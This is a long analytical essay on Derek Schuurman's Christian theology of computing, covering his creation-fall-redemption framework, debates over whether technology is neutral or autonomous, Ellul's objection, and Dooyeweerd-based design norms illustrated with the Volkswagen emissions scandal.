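# Derek Schuurman's "Shaping a Digital World": A Christian Account of Computer Technology

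## The book and its story of creation, fall and redemption

*Shaping a Digital World: Faith, Culture and Computer Technology* is a short Christian theology of computing by Derek Schuurman, an engineer and computer scientist. IVP Academic, an evangelical press, published the 138-page book in May 2013, when Schuurman was teaching at Redeemer University College in Ontario. He now chairs the computer science department at Calvin University in Michigan and, according to his staff page, directs a centre for faith and technology there.

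Before he taught, Schuurman spent about ten years in industry, working on the small computers inside motor drives, vehicles and robots. In an interview with the Beatrice Institute, *transcript for Episode 56* (2022), he remembers sitting in a cubicle and wondering what his faith had to do with his engineering work. Steve Bishop reports in his review, *Shaping a Digital World*, that the book grew out of notes on that question. The book opens by asking "what do bytes have to do with Christian beliefs?", a variation on the early Church writer Tertullian's question about what Athens has to do with Jerusalem. Schuurman wrote for Christian "practitioners and students" in computing, a phrase that Steven VanderLeest, an engineering professor at Calvin, quotes in Books & Culture's *Two Tales of Technology* (2014). The six chapters are an introduction, one each on creation, the fall, redemption and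 the future, and brief concluding thoughts.

That plan comes from the Reformed (or neo-Calvinist) tradition, the Dutch Protestant line of thought that runs from John Calvin through the theologian and statesman Abraham Kuyper. It holds that all of culture, not only church life, falls under Christ's authority. Schuurman learned much of it from Albert Wolters, a colleague at Redeemer and the author of *Creation Regained*. He takes a list of the aspects of reality from the philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd. His definition of technology comes from *Responsible Technology*, a 1986 book by a team of Christian scholars, edited by Stephen Monsma. Schuurman told the Beatrice Institute that in theology and philosophy he is "a user and not a developer", and most of the book's ideas are indeed older than his application of them to computers.

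The book was shortlisted for Canada's Word Awards in 2014, in the faith and culture category, according to Calvin University's companion site, *Shaping a Digital World*. InterVarsity Press lists a Portuguese translation, *Moldando um Mundo Digital*. The companion site links to 19 reviews, most of them in Christian outlets, so most of the published verdicts come from people who already share the book's starting point. An exception is the 2013 review in Publishers Weekly, whose reviewer found the book "technical and overly complex" in places but short enough to hold a lay reader.

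### Computing as part of creation

Schuurman reads the Bible as one continuous story, in which God makes a good world, human beings fall into sin, and Christ redeems the world and will finally restore it. He asks where computing belongs at each stage instead of looking for verses about computers. In *Technology and the Biblical Story*, a 2017 Ransom Fellowship essay that condenses the book's argument, he remarks that the word "computer" is in no Bible dictionary and warns against forcing proof-texts to fit.

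Schuurman places computer technology first in creation, which for him includes stars, trees and animals but also creation's "latent potential", everything that people could make from it. In his view, an engineer who builds the first computer uncovers something that God had already put within reach. His slides for the book define computer technology as a cultural activity in which people respond to God, freely and responsibly, by unfolding "the hardware and software possibilities in creation".

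Reformed writers also see this unfolding as a duty. They read Genesis 1:28, where God tells the first humans to fill the earth and subdue it, as a *cultural mandate*, a command both to develop creation and to care for it. Schuurman says in the 2017 essay that filling the earth means drawing out what is possible in art, farming, music, cooking and technology, and does not have to mean having lots of children. Jonathan Ebsworth (2020), in *Book review*, reports that Schuurman compares the naming of creatures with the naming of computer parts such as RAM and ROM, and finds a duty of stewardship in both. Ebsworth also reports that Schuurman regrets how often Christians have used the creation story to excuse damage to the planet.

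Schuurman argues that people make things because they bear the image of a God who makes things. He draws on Frederick Brooks, the computer scientist who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks asked why programming is fun and compared the programmer with a child making a mud pie. He thought the pleasure they both take must be "an image of God's delight in making things". Schuurman also uses the image of God to distinguish people from machines.

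God also built a rhythm of work and rest, the sabbath, into creation. Schuurman thinks people ignore it at their peril, even when their devices never stop. Ebsworth describes a fairly long passage on employees whose employers expect them to be reachable at all hours, and who end up in "continuous partial attention".

If God made the world, it follows almost immediately that God made computers possible, but the same reasoning applies to spyware. The mandate gives Schuurman's argument more support, since it means that God wants people to develop these possibilities, but it does not specify which ones a programmer should pursue. Schuurman draws on Wolters for a way to call computing good and spyware bad while tracing both to a good creation.

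### What the fall does to computing

Wolters distinguishes *structure*, what a thing is by creation, from *direction*, whether people turn it towards God's purposes or away from them. In this scheme, sin creates nothing of its own and lives on good things like a parasite. Schuurman's hard case is internet pornography, which distorts two things God created, the possibility of computers and human sexuality. Schuurman therefore considers it a false choice to call technology either good or bad, and asks instead which way people have directed it. Designers give technology some of its direction before anyone uses it, so he can hold this view and still deny that technology is neutral.

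The Patheos review *Technology, Sin and Goodness* notes the same double judgement in Schuurman's treatment of Cain, who builds the first city after murdering his brother. Sin taints every human artefact, including cities and software, but building them remains part of the mandate to fill the earth.

In his discussion questions, on another page of Calvin University's *Shaping a Digital World*, Schuurman asks whether any technologies are connected only to the fall and not to creation, and whether there are any that people can use only for sinful purposes. If structure always comes from creation, no technology can be connected only to the fall. The second question is harder. A torture rack obeys the laws of mechanics, but it is difficult to see how anyone could turn it towards God's purposes except by taking it apart.

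Good technology also comes from unbelievers. Douglas Groothuis (2013), in his review *Shaping a Digital World*, explains the Reformed doctrine of *common grace*, which holds that God also shows grace outside the redemption of individuals, so that people with no faith contribute to the good of culture. Ebsworth relates Schuurman's biblical example of the Israelites, who had to rely on Philistine blacksmiths. Ebsworth adds that Schuurman borrows Paul's advice about food offered to idols to say that Christians may enjoy technology while minding the effect on people whose faith is less mature.

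Schuurman uses the Tower of Babel to show that sin also misdirects the heart. The builders in Genesis 11 had a new technology for making bricks. They wanted to build a tower that reached heaven, make a name for themselves, and stay together, although God had told them to fill the earth. Their fault lay in what they expected the tower to do for them, and Schuurman tells his students that the story is "not a warning that civil engineering is sinful".

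Derek Schuurman calls the modern version of that expectation *technicism*, a term he took from the Dutch philosopher of technology Egbert Schuurman, and his slides define it as "the secularized faith in technology as savior or rescuer of the human condition". Ebsworth quotes the book on the three beliefs that mark technicism: that the development of ever more complex objects is inevitable, that all technological progress will improve human life, and that technology will also solve whatever problems it causes. Derek Schuurman concludes that people who hold these beliefs have put their ultimate trust in a created thing, which amounts to a religion and to idolatry.

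That argument depends mostly on the third belief, because it shields the other two from evidence. Whenever a device does harm, the believer can call for another device. Someone who merely expects the next vaccine to work doesn't hold this belief, and would change her mind if the trial failed. So the charge of idolatry fits those who hope to escape death by uploading their minds, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Schuurman often cites, but it does not obviously fit an ordinary hopeful engineer.

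Groothuis uses the word differently, for the claim that all of reality is mechanical and numerical. Schuurman usually calls that error reductionism, and the distinction is useful because a person can trust machines to save humanity without thinking that human beings are machines.

In his review *Shaping a Digital World*, Peter Anderson treats technicism and *informationism*, a similar faith in information, as the two essential categories in the book's account of misuse. Schuurman also discusses *scientism*, the claim that human reason can completely understand humanity and nature. He objects, in a passage VanderLeest quotes, that scientism and technicism both overlook the fact that "our problems are due to sin, not just a lack of knowledge". *Consumerism* covers the pursuit of the newest upgrade and the advertisements that reach people at vulnerable moments. Schuurman writes that "Scientism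 drives Technicism which, in turn, feeds Consumerism." This causal claim is weak, because people bought things they did not need long before most of them had any view about the reach of human reason.

### Whose fault is a software bug?

After the fall, in Genesis 3:18, the ground produces "thorns and thistles". Schuurman extends the curse to all work, "including computing and technology" (p. 54, quoted in the Christian Educators Journal review *Shaping a Digital World*). The reviewer understood him to count software bugs among the modern thorns. VanderLeest instead thought that Schuurman "demurs" when he has to choose between human sin and human limits as the cause of bugs.

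In 2022 Schuurman gave the Beatrice Institute a fuller answer. His first instinct had been to blame bugs on sin, since nobody wants them. He then imagined a world in which Adam had never fallen but people had still developed culture and eventually invented the computer. Schuurman thinks that even there, nobody could have written a million lines of code without a mistake. Sinless people would still be finite, and finite creatures get complicated things right by trying, testing and correcting.

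Schuurman distinguishes bugs themselves from the harm they do. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients overdoses, and some of them later died. Schuurman says this would not have happened without sin, because such harm comes from sloppiness, inadequate testing and ignoring good engineering practice. He advises accepting that humans are finite while fighting the effects of the fall.

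VanderLeest had already suggested in 2014 that the best answer may be to blame both finitude and sin, without trying to give each its share. Schuurman's division is neater, but it is a stronger claim. If an honest team tests as thoroughly as anyone could and still misses a fatal fault, then finitude alone has caused a death. Schuurman can deny this only by adding that no honest mistake would ever hurt anybody in an unfallen world. Perhaps he believes that, but the Therac-25 case is not evidence for it, since he attributes that failure to negligence. VanderLeest's looser answer is more useful, because serious software failures often involve both, and a programmer who blames finitude alone can easily excuse not having looked for the fault.

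### Ellul's objection

The thought experiment assumes that technology could have existed without the fall. Jacques Ellul, a French Protestant and one of the best-known critics of technological society, denied this. David Koyzis, a political scientist in the neo-Calvinist tradition, sets out the argument in the magazine Comment, drawing on Ellul's 1960 essay on the opening chapters of Genesis. Ellul held that Eden was perfect and complete, so Adam was called to live within it and had nothing to develop. Necessity entered the world through sin, and tools came with it. On this account there is no cultural mandate, and computing belongs to a second-best order that can slow the effects of sin but was not part of what God first wanted.

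Koyzis has three objections. First, Ellul treats law as the opposite of freedom, yet God lays down a law in Eden when he forbids the fruit of one tree. Second, it is unclear whether Ellul thought that Eden ever existed, and if he did not, his picture of it has no basis in fact. Third, if the fall added something new to the structure of the world, rather than merely misdirecting what was there, then redemption cannot restore creation and Christians have little guidance for ordinary work.

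The first objection damages Ellul's idea of freedom, but a ban on fruit does not show that God meant Adam to build anything. Schuurman has better evidence for that in the call to cultivate and keep the earth, which comes before the fall. The second objection is weak here because Schuurman's sinless programmer is as hypothetical as Ellul's Eden. The third shows that agreeing with Ellul has unwelcome consequences, but not that he misread Genesis. Convinced followers of Ellul will accept those consequences, though readers who already believe that redemption restores creation will not.

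Brian Janaszek, who debates Koyzis in the same exchange, rejects Ellul's account of Eden but keeps his warnings about technology. He says progress always involves some loss, and he asks what a labour union would be for in a world without sin. The same question applies to computing, since nobody in such a world would need spam filters or virus scanners. Ebsworth reports that Schuurman himself expects many technologies that deal with human brokenness to disappear in the end. So even on Schuurman's view, a good part of the industry exists because of the fall. He only has to defend the narrower claim that technology as such does not, and Genesis offers some support for that. His namesake Egbert Schuurman takes a similar position. He rejects Ellul's picture of technology as an autonomous, demonic power, yet Janaszek ends by quoting him on how technical development threatens Christian spirituality.

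Reviewers disagree about how much of this quarrel is in the book. Groothuis says that Schuurman argues against Ellul on the point, and Ebsworth lists "Is Technology a result of the fall?" among the questions he takes up. But one blogger who reviewed the book reports that its chapter on the fall does not discuss the Christian writers who have dismissed technology as a product of the fall. In Hearts & Minds Books' *Shaping a Digital World* (2013), Byron Borger says that Schuurman appreciates Ellul but faults him for offering too few norms to guide good technical work. Borger himself suggests that a poor view of creation may be the reason. These reports are compatible if Schuurman states the claim and names Ellul without working through Ellul's reading of Genesis. The 2017 essay is consistent with this, since Schuurman places technology in creation there and cites nothing by Ellul.

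### Redemption and the future

If the fall only misdirected technology, Christ's work can redirect it. Schuurman's main biblical text is Colossians 1:16–20, where Christ creates "all things", holds them together and reconciles them to God, and he takes the phrase to include computers. The aim is *shalom*, the biblical word for peace, which here means the flourishing of all creation. Schuurman writes that Christians in computing should look for "normative and responsible uses" of the technology that contribute to shalom (p. 117, quoted in the Christian Educators Journal review). He explains what this means through eight norms for design.

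Christians need not make their work different just for the sake of it. Ebsworth reports that Schuurman borrows from the historian George Marsden a list of four things faith might still affect: the motive for working well, the choice of what to work on, the questions people ask about the work, and their sense of the larger picture. These differences would not necessarily show in the code. A Christian would presumably write the same sorting algorithm as anyone else, but her faith might influence whether she chose to write software for a casino or a clinic.

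Schuurman rejects both of the usual attitudes to the future. Optimists trust technology to bring about a utopia, as in the original *Star Trek*, and pessimists expect it to destroy us, as in *The Terminator*. He thinks both are wrong to assume that technology decides our future. He told the Beatrice Institute that in the Bible technology is neither the villain nor the saviour. Reformed Journal's *Shaping a Digital World* (2014) quotes a line from the book that technology will "not rescue or restore us completely", which still allows for it to help a good deal.

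Schuurman likes to ask students how the story ends. Many say there will be harps in heaven, but they are much less sure about computers, though harps are technology too. Schuurman points out that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, which suggests that some human culture will last. In Isaiah 60 the ships of Tarshish, which the theologian Richard Mouw describes as instruments of pagan commerce, arrive in Zion to serve God. In Revelation 21 the kings of the earth bring in the splendour of the nations, and in Micah 4 people beat their swords into ploughshares.

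Schuurman returned to the question in October 2025 in *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven*, published in Christianity Today, this time including artificial intelligence. He discusses the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto on how AI will save the world, chatbots that imitate the dead, and *dataism*, the belief that reality is nothing but information. He applies his 2013 framework unchanged. AI arises from patterns that God put into creation, sin misdirects it, and technicists mistake it for salvation. God alone builds the new creation, so AI can neither hasten nor derail it. But if God is reconciling "all things", Schuurman argues, then the new creation will include all the possibilities of the old one, including AI. He admits that this is speculation, but cites Wolters, who saw no reason to doubt that computer technology and jazz would survive "largely intact".

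The weak step in Schuurman's argument is the one from "all things" to all possibilities. Swords are among the possibilities of creation, but in Micah they are beaten into plowshares, while the ships of Tarshish remain ships and are put to a new use. Schuurman's texts support the hope that God will keep and redirect some of what people have made, but they give no rule for telling in advance which inventions those will be.

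## Why technology is neither neutral nor autonomous

Before telling the biblical story, Schuurman argues against two common views that would leave Christian programmers with little to decide. *Instrumentalism* is the view that a technical artefact is a neutral tool whose value depends only on its use. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology is an autonomous force beyond human control.

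### What the definition assumes

The slides take their definition of computer technology from page 23 of the book, where Schuurman calls it "a distinct cultural activity" in which people "exercise freedom and responsibility in response to God". They unfold creation's possibilities with tools and procedures, "for practical ends or purposes". He adapted this definition from *Responsible Technology*, which describes people as "forming and transforming the natural creation" rather than unfolding its possibilities. His wording suits computing better, since a programmer transforms very little natural material, but it also assumes, as he believes, that the possibilities existed before anyone found them.

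Technology is cultural, like music and law, but its practical ends help set it apart from them. Ebsworth explains that people can respond to God for good or ill, so a programmer who never thinks about God is still responding. The tools of technology include programming languages and microprocessors, and people needed other sophisticated tools to make these.

The words "freedom and responsibility" in Schuurman's definition exclude both views he rejects. If people are free when they make computers, no autonomous force compels them, and if they are responsible for what they make, they can't leave every moral question to the user. But the definition doesn't prove either point. A determinist would answer that Schuurman has defined something that doesn't exist. An instrumentalist could agree that programming is a responsible activity and still think the finished program is neutral.

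The instrumentalist's answer works because the *Responsible Technology* definition covers only the activity. VanderLeest has always found this unsatisfying because it leaves the results of the activity with the awkward name "technological artifact". He prefers the philosopher Carl Mitcham's account, in which technology includes objects, activities, knowledge and the will behind them, and he was glad that Schuurman goes on to call devices technology anyway. The debate over neutrality is mostly about devices, so Schuurman needs a separate argument about them.

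### The case against neutrality

That argument starts from design, which makes some things easier and others harder. Schuurman quotes the media critic Neil Postman, who wrote that "embedded in every tool is an ideological bias", and he borrows two questions from the writer Andy Crouch, who asks what a technology makes possible and what it makes impossible or more difficult. He also relies on Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who coined "the medium is the message". Schuurman takes McLuhan to mean that a medium has a bias that goes far beyond the content of any one message. Television, for example, turns everything it carries into entertainment, including politics. Groothuis applies this idea to the theologian Carl Henry's wish for more Christians on radio and television. He replies that their presence would not change the media themselves, and that "one cannot write systematic theology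 on Twitter".

The next premise is that using a tool changes people's habits and surroundings to suit it. In his 2017 Ransom Fellowship essay, Schuurman gives the example of the car. People built their cities around roads, and now they live, work, shop and worship in places that have little to do with each other. He also cites the writer Nicholas Carr on a study that found that relying on GPS can affect the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Schuurman explains, brains change in response to what people do, so learning the violin presumably changes them too.

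Computers add their own bias. They can only process what someone has quantified, so computer technology tends, in Schuurman's words (quoted by Ebsworth), to "emphasize speed and the abstraction and quantification of things". A school's database will record every pupil's attendance to the day but have no field for curiosity, even if nobody at the school dislikes it.

These premises show that technology has effects, but earthquakes also have effects, and we don't consider them value-laden. Schuurman's conclusion also requires that somebody chose the design and could have chosen differently. This is usually true, although a technology's effects can go far beyond what its designers intended, as the clock's did.

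*A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers* (Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest, 2022) suggests that monks may have invented the clock to depict the movement of the heavens. The monks soon used it to gather for prayer at more regular times. People later used it to monitor labourers, set mealtimes and synchronise meetings, and eventually to specify deadlines to the minute. Ebsworth reports that Schuurman's 2013 book also uses the clock, as an analogy for what computers have done to the pace of life.

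Once a society has organised itself around a device, the device's effects on a person no longer depend only on how that person uses it. A man who hates deadlines gains little by throwing away his watch, because his train still leaves at 8:14. An instrumentalist can accept the history above as a case of monks and employers using the same neutral device for different purposes, but she will find the man's situation harder to explain.

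Peter Anderson objects to the way Schuurman moves between computers and other technologies such as clocks, cars and televisions. Anderson notes that Schuurman defines a computer precisely, as an electronic machine that takes in data, processes and stores it according to a program, and produces a result (p. 22). Schuurman then immediately discusses how people respond to technology in general (pp. 24–26), and he keeps switching between "computer technology", "technology" and "media". Anderson adds that everyone who writes about technology and Christian morality has this difficulty.

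Schuurman's loose terms weaken his argument, though he could reply that whatever is true of all technology is true of computers, and that his point about quantification is specific to them. A television does roughly one thing, while a computer can keep a hospital's records or run a slot machine, depending on the program. Groothuis dislikes a feature of one service, Twitter, and that doesn't count against computers in general. Much of what people call the bias of computers is the bias of particular programs, which programmers could rewrite.

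### Guns and Joseph Pitt

In his discussion questions, Schuurman asks whether the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is an example of instrumentalism. It is a nearly perfect example. According to Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices*, the National Rifle Association uses the slogan to argue that guns are innocent means and that the only important question is who uses them and for what purpose.

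VanderLeest (2003), in *Exposing the Values of Technology through the Liberal Arts*, says that engineering students readily accept the slogan that people, not guns, kill people. He thinks it presents a false choice, because the person does the killing and the gun makes it possible or at least much easier. Students reply that people can use a gun to hunt deer or to rob a bank. VanderLeest answers that a gun still has specific features, mostly by design, and he would judge it by how likely people are to use it ethically given those features. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* makes a similar point by comparing guns with pillows. People have smothered relatives with pillows, but guns are "much more biased toward killing people".

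The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is partly true, since courts hold the shooter responsible. But it doesn't follow that guns have no effect on how many people die, or that the companies that make and sell them bear no responsibility.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of the view that technology is neutral. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and artefacts do not endorse anything. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts, but they cannot. Therefore artefacts contain either no values or only trivial ones.

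Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the Long Island parkways in New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses built them low to block buses and so keep Black people who used public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's challenge doesn't depend on it. He asks his opponents to find the racism in the blueprint. They can point to the height of the bridge, but the blueprint also gives the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call one figure a value and not the other. He also asks whose values a university football stadium embodies when the university's president sees it as a symbol of prestige and the players see it as a step towards a professional career.

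Miller replies with his own test, under which an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. He gives the example of city benches with high bars between the seats, which prevent homeless people from sleeping on them. The last condition will often be hard to meet, since a council could say that the bars help elderly people to stand up.

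Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's arguments unconvincing but still thinks Pitt is wrong. Pitt treats a bridge as only a physical object, but people made it for a purpose, and nobody can describe it properly without mentioning its function and their intentions, which investigators can discover by ordinary means. This reply seems better than Miller's. An investigator can learn nothing about intentions from a height on a blueprint alone, but might learn a good deal by reading it alongside a planner's letters about buses.

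Pitt is still right that tools do not want anything, and that anyone who finds a value in an artefact should be able to say whose it is and how they know. His critics have also shown less than Schuurman needs. Heyndels points out that Pitt claims artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute him, and his critics can accept that other artefacts are neutral. But Schuurman agrees with Postman, who wrote about "every tool". A spoon is biased towards some uses, such as eating soup, but it would be odd to call that bias a moral value.

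In his review of the book, VanderLeest worries that Schuurman's term "value-laden" can suggest that a tool makes moral choices, although Schuurman doesn't intend this. He proposes "biased" instead, a word he had already recommended to teachers in 2003 because it leaves ethical agency with people. It also covers values that nobody chose deliberately. For example, he says the car has built into it the value of letting an individual travel anywhere at any time, though the first car makers probably never thought about it.

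Schuurman titled a section of his 2017 essay "Technology has a Bias", but still called technology value-laden in its first sentence. He may need both terms. "Biased" is the safer description of what all tools have in common, even simple ones like spoons. But it leaves open whether a particular bias is good or bad, and Schuurman wants designers to answer that question too.

### The case against autonomy

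Determinists often appeal to the *technological imperative*, the idea that people will or must build whatever they can. Schuurman sums up this attitude in his slides as "Resistance is futile". The claim that they must is mistaken, because being able to build something is no reason to build it. Ebsworth reports that Schuurman would ideally have computing projects directed by specialists in the field they serve, such as medicine, rather than by technologists.

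The word "will" is harder. Brue and colleagues reject the idea that an impersonal force compels engineers, and their main example is the Wright brothers, who built their aeroplane because they delighted in tinkering. The example is weak because this delight explains why the brothers built an aeroplane, but doesn't show that nobody else would have done so. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had seventy thousand dollars for the same project, and his machine crashed into the Potomac little more than a week before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. A determinist would say that if the brothers had stayed in their bicycle shop, somebody else would soon have flown.

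The Amish are a much better example, and Schuurman includes them in his discussion questions. These traditional Christian communities choose which technologies to admit, despite their reputation for rejecting technology. Christianity Today's *Learning Technological Discernment from the Amish* describes a man who wanted to buy a hay baler to make his work more efficient. His community asked what would happen to relationships if workers no longer had to work together. After studying the Amish for three years, Ems came to think that the real question about a technology is "what it asks us to give up" (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*). Some businesses now advertise word processors and telephones adapted for Amish customers.

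A Baylor University (2024) study guide cites the sociologist Donald Kraybill on the values that have let the Amish control technology "rather than letting it control them", and warns against romanticising or dismissing their compromises. The example supports Schuurman's claim that technology is neither neutral nor autonomous, because the Amish would have no reason to discuss a hay baler if they thought that it was neutral or that they had to accept it.

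But they are choosing among machines that other people have invented, so their example shows that a community can refuse a technology, not that anyone can stop its development. They also choose as a group, whereas a single office worker who gives up email will probably lose her job.

Schuurman describes four ways Christians respond to technology, based loosely on the theologian Richard Niebuhr's book *Christ and Culture*. Some reject it, and Ebsworth says Schuurman doesn't dismiss them lightly. Some are indifferent, because they see no conflict between technology and their faith. Others embrace it uncritically and get caught up in the hope of progress. Schuurman wants Christians to cultivate responsible technology instead, which means recognising the values in it and using Scripture as a guide to make the world better.

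Indifference to technology makes sense if tools are neutral, and people who think progress is inevitable easily embrace it uncritically. Hardly anyone would argue for irresponsible cultivation, so the term "responsible cultivation" gives little guidance until Schuurman adds norms for design. The Amish are hard to place among these responses because they refuse many technologies, but the way they decide which to accept is closer to cultivation than to rejection.

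### How free are the makers?

Schuurman presents instrumentalism and determinism as two philosophies, but people often hold both. Michael Shallis, whom Aberystwyth University cites in its account of determinism, observed that determinists commonly believe that technology is neutral too. A developer might say that someone was bound to build the product anyway, and that what people do with it is up to them. Either excuse would relieve him of responsibility, which is a good reason for Schuurman to oppose both.

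Schuurman's denials that technology is neutral and that it is autonomous may not fit together. He likes to quote John Culkin's summary of McLuhan, "We shape our tools and thereafter they shape us." If tools shape the people who make the next tools, those people may be less free than his definition of technology implies. VanderLeest concedes in the 2003 paper that engineers see only the solutions their culture has conditioned them to recognise.

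Technology can be neither neutral nor autonomous as long as it shapes what people do without compelling them. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan* makes this distinction about guns, which do not force anyone to kill but can incline their owners to act in certain ways. People can resist an inclination, especially once they have noticed it, and VanderLeest wants engineers to study history and philosophy so that they will notice more. On this view freedom comes in degrees, so a town had far more choice about cars before it built its suburbs than it has now.

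Some people also have more freedom than others, which is easy to miss when Culkin writes "we". The philosopher James K. A. Smith uses the word the same way in his endorsement of the book, where he writes of smartphones that "we make them, but they mold us". A few thousand people design smartphones, and billions of others live with the results. Schuurman's case for freedom and responsibility is convincing for the designers and for communities that can decide together, as the Amish do, but it is much weaker for someone whose employer gives her a phone and expects her to answer it on Sunday.

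## Eight norms for designing and using computers, and their use in teaching

Schuurman asks Christians to cultivate technology responsibly and offers eight norms for doing so. He took the method from *Responsible Technology*, which based it on Herman Dooyeweerd's theory that everything in the world exists and functions in fifteen ways.

### The fifteen aspects

Dooyeweerd called these ways *modal aspects*. In his order they are the numerical, spatial, kinematic (movement), physical, biotic (life), sensitive (feeling), logical, historical, lingual, social, economic, aesthetic, juridical, ethical and faith aspects. *Cosmonomic Philosophy*, an online introduction to Dooyeweerd, explains that one thing, such as a rose or a computer program, has several aspects, and that many things share the same aspect. The fifteen aspects are therefore not kinds of thing. Strauss's *The Best Known but Least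 Understood Part of Dooyeweerd’s Philosophy* reports that Dooyeweerd once said academics knew this part of his philosophy best and understood it least.

Calvin University's companion site for the book includes a discussion question on how each aspect applies when someone uses a personal computer. For example, a tenant might email her landlord about a broken boiler. Her computer turns the message into numbers, arranges letters on a screen, moves a pointer and uses electricity. Her eyes get tired and she feels annoyed. She works out what the lease entitles her to, shapes a draft, finds the words and opens with a polite greeting. The email costs her less than a solicitor's letter and reads well if she takes trouble over it. She is claiming a right, she ought to show some consideration for a landlord who has just come out of hospital, and she trusts that the email will arrive.

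The laws of arithmetic and electricity hold for the computer whatever anyone does, but the tenant can be rude, unclear or unfair. Ebsworth explains that norms, unlike laws, require people to exercise freedom and responsibility. Dooyeweerd's norms begin with the logical aspect, because people can reason badly. Schuurman's eight norms begin one aspect later, with the historical, perhaps because programmers already know that logic matters.

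Dooyeweerd thought that nobody could fully explain one aspect in terms of another. Schuurman uses this idea to argue against *reductionism*, which treats everything as number or mechanism. He quotes the philosopher Auguste Comte, who believed that every inquiry comes down to numbers. Ebsworth reports that Schuurman sees a growing risk of reductionism in technical degrees as they become more specialised. The Christian Educators Journal reviewer notes that Schuurman also warns against trying to understand God through code (p. 40).

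Dooyeweerd's scheme doesn't refute Comte, because it assumes that justice is more than numbers, and Comte could have denied that justice deserves its own place on the list. The scheme is more useful as a habit of asking about the other aspects of a program after improving one of them, such as by halving its response time.

### From aspects to design norms

*Queries for the Design Norms* (Foster, Foster and Frisch, 2024) explains that *Responsible Technology* derived eight principles from Dooyeweerd's aspects to help designers show love to God and their neighbour. For instance, the economic aspect became a norm of stewardship, and the juridical aspect became a norm of justice.

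The number of norms varies between sources. Mei (2022), in *Design norms aim to shape students into thinking Christian engineers*, lists seven for Calvin's engineering programme. Calvin University's *Summary of Design Norms for Technology* also has seven, but a newer version, *Summary of “Design Norms” for Technology*, restores the social norm, making eight. Foster and colleagues say that the 2022 *Christian Field Guide* added a ninth. VanderLeest (2008), in *Wider and Deeper Norms for Technology Design*, names a series of authors who had already revised the list.

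If God built these norms into creation, disagreement over how many there are is a slight problem for Schuurman's account, since physicists don't publish competing lists of the laws of motion. Schuurman could reply that people's knowledge of these fixed norms can change. That seems fair, but it also means that the exact number of norms shouldn't matter much.

### What the norms ask

Schuurman mostly keeps Dooyeweerd's names and illustrates each norm from computing. Under the *historical and cultural* norm, designers should fit a technology to the culture it enters, relieving burdens while preserving what is good. New software at a company, for example, should accommodate its users rather than force them to adapt to it (p. 80, quoted by Groothuis). The *lingual* norm calls for clear and open communication, so manuals should be easy to understand and error messages should help people fix the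 problem.

The *social* norm covers courtesy and etiquette. Schuurman writes that email and social networks are "no substitute for face-to-face communication" because they leave out body language, facial expressions and intonation. VanderLeest, in Books & Culture, asks why video calls, which transmit all three, are not good enough. He suspects that physical presence matters in itself, partly because nobody can mute a person in the same room. This explanation is better than Schuurman's, which becomes weaker as video technology improves.

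The *economic* norm is about stewardship of money, the environment and people's work. Schuurman's example is the waste from constantly upgrading phones and computers. The *aesthetic* norm is "delightful harmony" between form and function (p. 89), and Schuurman extends it to writing code, which most users never see.

The *juridical* norm requires justice. Here Schuurman discusses surveillance, intellectual property, open-source software and the *digital divide* between people who have useful technology and people who can't afford it. The *ethical* norm requires due care towards everyone a design affects. VanderLeest mentions the book's discussions of design for people with visual impairments and of who is responsible when a software bug causes an accident. This norm also covers robots.

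Under the *faith* norm, designers should make devices that people can depend on, and nobody should put their ultimate trust in a device (p. 105). These demands conflict more than Schuurman seems to allow, because people find it easiest to rely too much on things that work, such as a navigation app that rarely gets them lost.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Calvin University's discussion questions include which norms Volkswagen violated in its emissions scandal, and how students would have responded if the company had asked them to change the software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 American diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the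 legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Volkswagen most obviously violated the lingual norm. In Calvin University's newer summary, this norm concerns whether a product performs as advertised, and Volkswagen had advertised these cars as clean. The company violated the juridical norm by breaking the law and by cheating competitors who had paid to obey it. It violated the ethical norm because people near busy roads breathed the fumes, and the economic norm because stewardship includes looking after the air, even though the software saved the company money. It also violated the faith norm because neither owners nor regulators could rely on the cars to meet their specifications, although the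 software itself reliably did what Volkswagen intended for years.

The remaining norms fit the case less well. The scandal did social harm by damaging the company's relationships with customers and dealers, but the lie caused that harm. One could object under the cultural norm that the engineers fitted the software to a laboratory test instead of the towns where people drove. The cars more or less satisfied the aesthetic norm, since plenty of people enjoyed driving them.

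A prosecutor can call Volkswagen's emissions scheme a fraud without using these norms. But fraud wrongs the people it deceives, and Volkswagen hadn't sold anything to a child with asthma who lived beside a motorway. Under the ethical and economic norms, the harm to that child matters, and it would still matter if the company had published its real emissions and the law had allowed them.

The norms are less helpful on how an engineer should respond, because they don't cover whether to refuse, resign or call the regulator. They might have helped more at an earlier stage. According to the US Justice Department, Volkswagen's engineers realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the stricter American limits and still attract enough customers. At that point they had to choose between norms, but could do so without lying.

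### When the norms conflict

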